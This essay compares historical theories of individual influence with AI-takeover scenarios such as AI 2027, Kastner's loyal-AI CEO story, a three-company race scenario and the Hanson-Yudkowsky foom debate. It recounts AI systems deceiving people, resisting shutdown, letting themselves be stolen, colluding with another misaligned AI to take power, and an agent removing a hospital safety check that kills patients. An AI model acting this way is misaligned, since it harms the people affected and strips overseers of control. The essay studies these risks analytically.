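Armies have started to need fewer soldiers at the front. ISS Africa's *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* describes an April 2026 announcement by Ukrainian officials that Russian soldiers had surrendered to an assault by ground robots and drones alone. But such machines still need operators, mechanics and factory workers, who can refuse to cooperate.

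80,000 Hours, in its introduction to an interview with Davidson, connected the argument to democracy, which it said spread when industrial countries needed educated citizens to stay competitive. This explanation is similar to Charles Tilly's account of how rulers bargained with their subjects. The Soviet Union also needed educated workers, so this need does not guarantee democracy, but citizens can put pressure on a ruler who needs their work by withholding it. The studies of leaders' deaths suggest that leaders matter more where institutions are weak, and a ruler who needed nobody's labour would be less constrained than any autocrat in those studies.

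### The company head with loyal machines

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025), a story published by the AI Futures Project, borrows its company and timetable from *AI 2027*. OpenBrain's chief executive fears that the government will push him aside, so he secretly has the company's AI systems made loyal to him. The President then creates an Oversight Committee that decides by vote, as in *AI 2027*, but the AI that advises the members and carries out their decisions already works for the chief executive. He needs no military coup and ends up like a Japanese shogun, holding the real power while a president keeps the title.

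Kastner assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they intend, but that nobody can reliably check what those goals are. The story also requires one company and one country to be far ahead, and a chief executive who wants to rule. Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator this way at 2–20% if no AI takeover happens. That means an overall chance of 1–10% for someone who thinks an AI takeover is 50% likely.

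The first two assumptions conflict, as Kastner acknowledges. If nobody can tell what goals an AI has, it is hard to see how developers could be sure of giving it the right ones. The chief executive has the same problem, because he could not tell a loyal AI from one that was only using him. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a reader argued that people who seize power with AI would have to trust it and could not easily use humans to control it, so their attempt would also make an AI takeover easier. A ruler who no longer needs people who might refuse his orders may also have nobody to help him resist the AI.

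Another reader, commenting on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, doubted that subtle manipulation could change politics enough for the chief executive to take over. The reader guessed that it would improve his odds at most tenfold, for example from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, but said they knew little about how easily social media can shift the balance of power.

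The chief executive only partly fits great-man theory. His ambition matters a great deal, since a more scrupulous person in his post would not have given the order, but his abilities matter much less. The AI writes his speeches, tells him what to post and talks his rivals out of grabbing power themselves. He still depends on other people at the start, when a few compliant employees have to give him access without asking questions.

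OpenAI's founders worried about a similar danger. In an email later released in Elon Musk's lawsuit, Ilya Sutskever told him it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to. Kastner wants early transparency, oversight of everyone at an AI company and security systems that no single person or AI fully understands. These measures would make a leader depend on other people's consent even when he no longer needed their labour. Kastner thinks a sufficiently concerned government could achieve this much more easily than it could prevent misalignment.

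### An AI as the decisive individual

If the AI does not obey, it may itself become the decisive individual. In an interview with Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo described a future directed by "the values of one to 10 minds" and said that at present nobody decides what those values will be.

A superhuman AI like Agent-5 in *AI 2027*, which wins people's trust by deceiving them, would fail Carlyle's test of character because his heroes were sincere. But it would fit the causal claim of great-man theory, that individuals shape history, better than any human. Unlike Tolstoy's Napoleon at Borodino, a superintelligence running on thousands of machines could make a plan, watch it unfold and carry out much of it itself.

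Spencer would trace the AI back to the society that produced it. It would have learned from text that humanity wrote, on chips that thousands of companies helped to make, and a company in a hurry would have chosen what to reward. Like Spencer's human leaders, the AI could still be a cause of what followed. How much this particular AI matters depends on whether another in its place would have done the same, and the misalignment of China's AI in *AI 2027* suggests that it might.

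William James answered Spencer by arguing that unusual ability arises independently of what society needs. This argument works less well for an AI than for a person, because AI companies train models for the abilities customers want. The same market therefore helps both to produce a model and to select it. James's argument applies better to goals that developers didn't intend a model to have, since nobody asks for them.

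Researchers could test whether an AI is replaceable, which historians cannot do for Napoleon. They could train the same model several times, changing only the random numbers that training starts from, and compare the resulting goals. If the goals were similar, it would hardly matter which run produced the AI. If they differed widely, humanity's future might depend on chance in training, much as a kingdom's once depended on who was born heir to the throne. The test would require a reliable way to identify a model's goals, which nobody has in Kastner's story.

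### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the lone project

A chief executive or an AI could act this freely only if one project got far ahead of everyone else. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky began debating on their shared blog whether this was likely, and they later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky expected what he called "foom". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him defining it as a fast, local increase in capability. It would take weeks or hours and leave one AI far ahead of anything else.

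Hanson asked readers to imagine a company that uses its tools to build better tools, keeps the improvements to itself and ends up able to dominate most industries. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart set out a plan for computer tools that would help improve one another, and six years later his team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson thought Engelbart fell short because building good tools takes thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

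Hanson also listed conditions that help one competitor get far ahead of the rest. Early winners gain more if each success makes the next one easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. They gain less if ideas leak, if companies share technical standards or if they need one another's products. In a later post, *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson counted only three sudden, lasting increases in the growth of human capacities, which came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The gains were more widely shared each time. Dozens of other factors had caused no such jump, so he doubted that AI's ability to redesign itself would be enough to cause one.

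In the original debate, Yudkowsky argued that self-improvement would break with past growth because the AI being improved would also be doing the improving. He compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. At 10% a year, an investor who spends the interest receives five times the original sum in interest over 50 years, while one who reinvests it each year ends up with about 117 times the original sum. Yudkowsky thought an AI that could rewrite its own methods of thinking might grow even faster, or might stall if each improvement made the next one harder, but he considered steady growth in between unlikely.

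Yudkowsky and Hanson have each been right about something since then. The leading systems have come from companies with billions of dollars and huge data centres, whereas Yudkowsky suspected in 2008 that a desktop computer could run a mind about as formidable as a human's. The companies have also stayed within a few months of each other, which fits Hanson's point about leaking ideas. But Hanson told AI Impacts, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that intelligence depends on having many fairly specialized tools. He had also praised Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand. General methods that learn from data have done far better.

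It is still unclear what will happen when AI does most of the research. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, few people now expect an overnight leap, because experiments take time. But if three years of progress happened in one, a company that could run 10 million digital workers at the start of the year could run about 270 million smarter ones by the end. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson as expecting that, at some point in the next few centuries, the world economy may start doubling every few months or faster, compared with every 15 years now. In that future, many people and companies would share the growth, so no single leader would control it, but governments might still struggle to keep up.

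### Buterin's objection

Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a related objection in *My response to AI 2027*. He pointed out that in the scenario's race ending, the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly improves, yet the same scenario expects cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put air filters and disease sensors in buildings.

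Buterin's main example is the scenario's engineered pandemic. He suggests that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warning of infection by a factor of 3, and even a crude boost to people's immune systems by a factor of 1.5, which together make a factor of 18. Someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so the average would fall to one or fewer and outbreaks would die out. The estimated reductions are rough guesses, and Buterin accepts that an attack by a powerful AI would still be extremely dangerous. But he argues that even a good chance of partial failure might deter an AI that already had a comfortable position to lose.

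Buterin makes the same argument about hacking and persuasion. Software developers with powerful AI could find the flaws in their code before releasing it. Someone facing a brilliant manipulator could get help from an AI only slightly less brilliant. Buterin therefore treats the size of the leading AI's advantage as something people can change. He fears that building one dominant AI in the hope that it is benevolent would leave people without the means to resist it if it were not.

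Buterin acknowledges that all this requires defences that the leading AI does not control. His argument fails if the AI controls local security forces, can disable every defence by hacking, or can persuade people that they do not need any. In *AI 2027* people hand the leading AI more and more of the economy before it attacks, so it might well install the sensors itself. The second-strongest AI, which is Chinese, is also misaligned and has no reason to protect anybody. Buterin has shown that the AI's clean victory in the scenario is less certain than it looks, but his defence needs a strong AI that is loyal to its users.

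Spreading AI widely, as he recommends, is also risky because it arms attackers as well as defenders. He acknowledges that the argument is speculative, and he would still like to slow superintelligence down because each extra year gives defenders more time to prepare.

### Several superhuman AIs at once

The AI Futures Project described a closer race in its January 2026 scenario, in which two American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, start 2027 only a month behind OpenBrain. All three companies are afraid to slow down, and they rush AI agents to market to pay for more computing power. One of NeuroMorph's agents removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. The deaths alarm the public and make the government more willing to act when evidence against Agent-4 leaks. Competition makes the companies more reckless, but because of it outsiders also see the danger earlier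 than they do in *AI 2027*.

The three companies' models turn out differently. Elaris sells reliability, so it keeps its AI's reasoning readable for longer, and its model ends up loyal. The President has this model and Agent-4 test each other, then orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. But Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and allied with China's own misaligned AI. Agent-4 then offers its services to governments that fear American domination, and more than a dozen accept.

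By late November the two misaligned AIs have access to many weapons but put their chance of taking over at only 10%. They expect to fall behind because America has more computing power, so they offer to leave Earth alone in return for three-quarters of the rest of the universe. Elaris's model negotiates the terms, and the White House accepts them. Most other leaders know only about the public part of the deal, an arms control treaty.

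Agent-4 is far cleverer than any human in this story, yet it has to find allies, exploit small countries' fear of a large one and settle before the balance of power shifts against it. European ministers in the eighteenth century worked under similar pressures. The terms of the settlement also depended on more than power. The two AIs estimated that fighting would win them 10% of the universe on average, but they got 75% by settling. The American side gave up about a 90% chance of winning for a guaranteed 25%, which makes sense only because it dreaded a war far more than the AIs did.

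Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed about such a world too. Hanson thought AIs with different aims would respect laws that protect humans, because they would rely on the same laws themselves. Yudkowsky thought that AIs able to inspect one another's code could easily agree to cut humans out. The scenario is closer to Yudkowsky's view, since people keep Earth mainly because one powerful AI is on their side.

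More companies make it more likely that at least one AI is loyal. If each of three models had an independent 30% chance of being loyal, there would be a 66% chance that at least one was loyal, but also a 97% chance that at least one was not. So competition helps people only if a loyal AI can hold off a disloyal one, and the author is unsure which would have the advantage. A loyal AI has human support and does not need to keep up a false story, while a disloyal one can break laws without asking permission.

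The scenario cannot show how much competition alone would change, because its author also made Agent-4 resist being shut down and assumed slightly easier alignment and a somewhat more competent government. The author was surprised by how much the outcome resembled the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. The similarity is weak evidence of robustness, since the AI that enforces the final deal came from *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo found the sequence a little too fast and too optimistic, and thought the United States might have kept racing or the crisis might have led to a world war.

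### What the answer depends on

The table shows who would have most influence in four situations.

| | The AIs obey | The AIs do not obey |
|---|---|---|
| **One system is far ahead** | Whoever controls it, so that person's character could matter more than any past ruler's (Kastner) | The AI, with goals that come from its training (the race ending of *AI 2027*) |
| **Rivals have comparable systems** | Several leaders, who need their own people less but still have to keep up with each other | Several AIs bargaining among themselves, while people depend on any that are loyal (AI Futures Project) |

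A president with obedient AIs who no longer needed soldiers or taxpayers would still have to worry about rival countries of comparable power. Competition between countries might even select leaders more strictly, because citizens could no longer hold a president back, and a leader who insisted on making decisions personally would lose to one who let AI make them faster.

A lead over rivals matters more when research is faster. *AI 2027* expects a superhuman AI researcher to speed up research 25-fold. At that rate, a company that had one a month before its rivals would make about two years of ordinary progress in that month, and a company with a three-month lead would make about six years of progress. Its rivals would make some progress too, and theft or departing staff would narrow the gap. The lead would matter much less if research had to wait for slow experiments or new factories.

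Rivals also have to stay independent if they are to constrain a leader. In Kastner's story, OpenBrain is three to six months ahead of the other American companies, but its chief executive still wants to eliminate them because their AI systems limit what his can do without being noticed. To beat China, the President transfers their computing power to OpenBrain. The same measure helps to save humanity in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.
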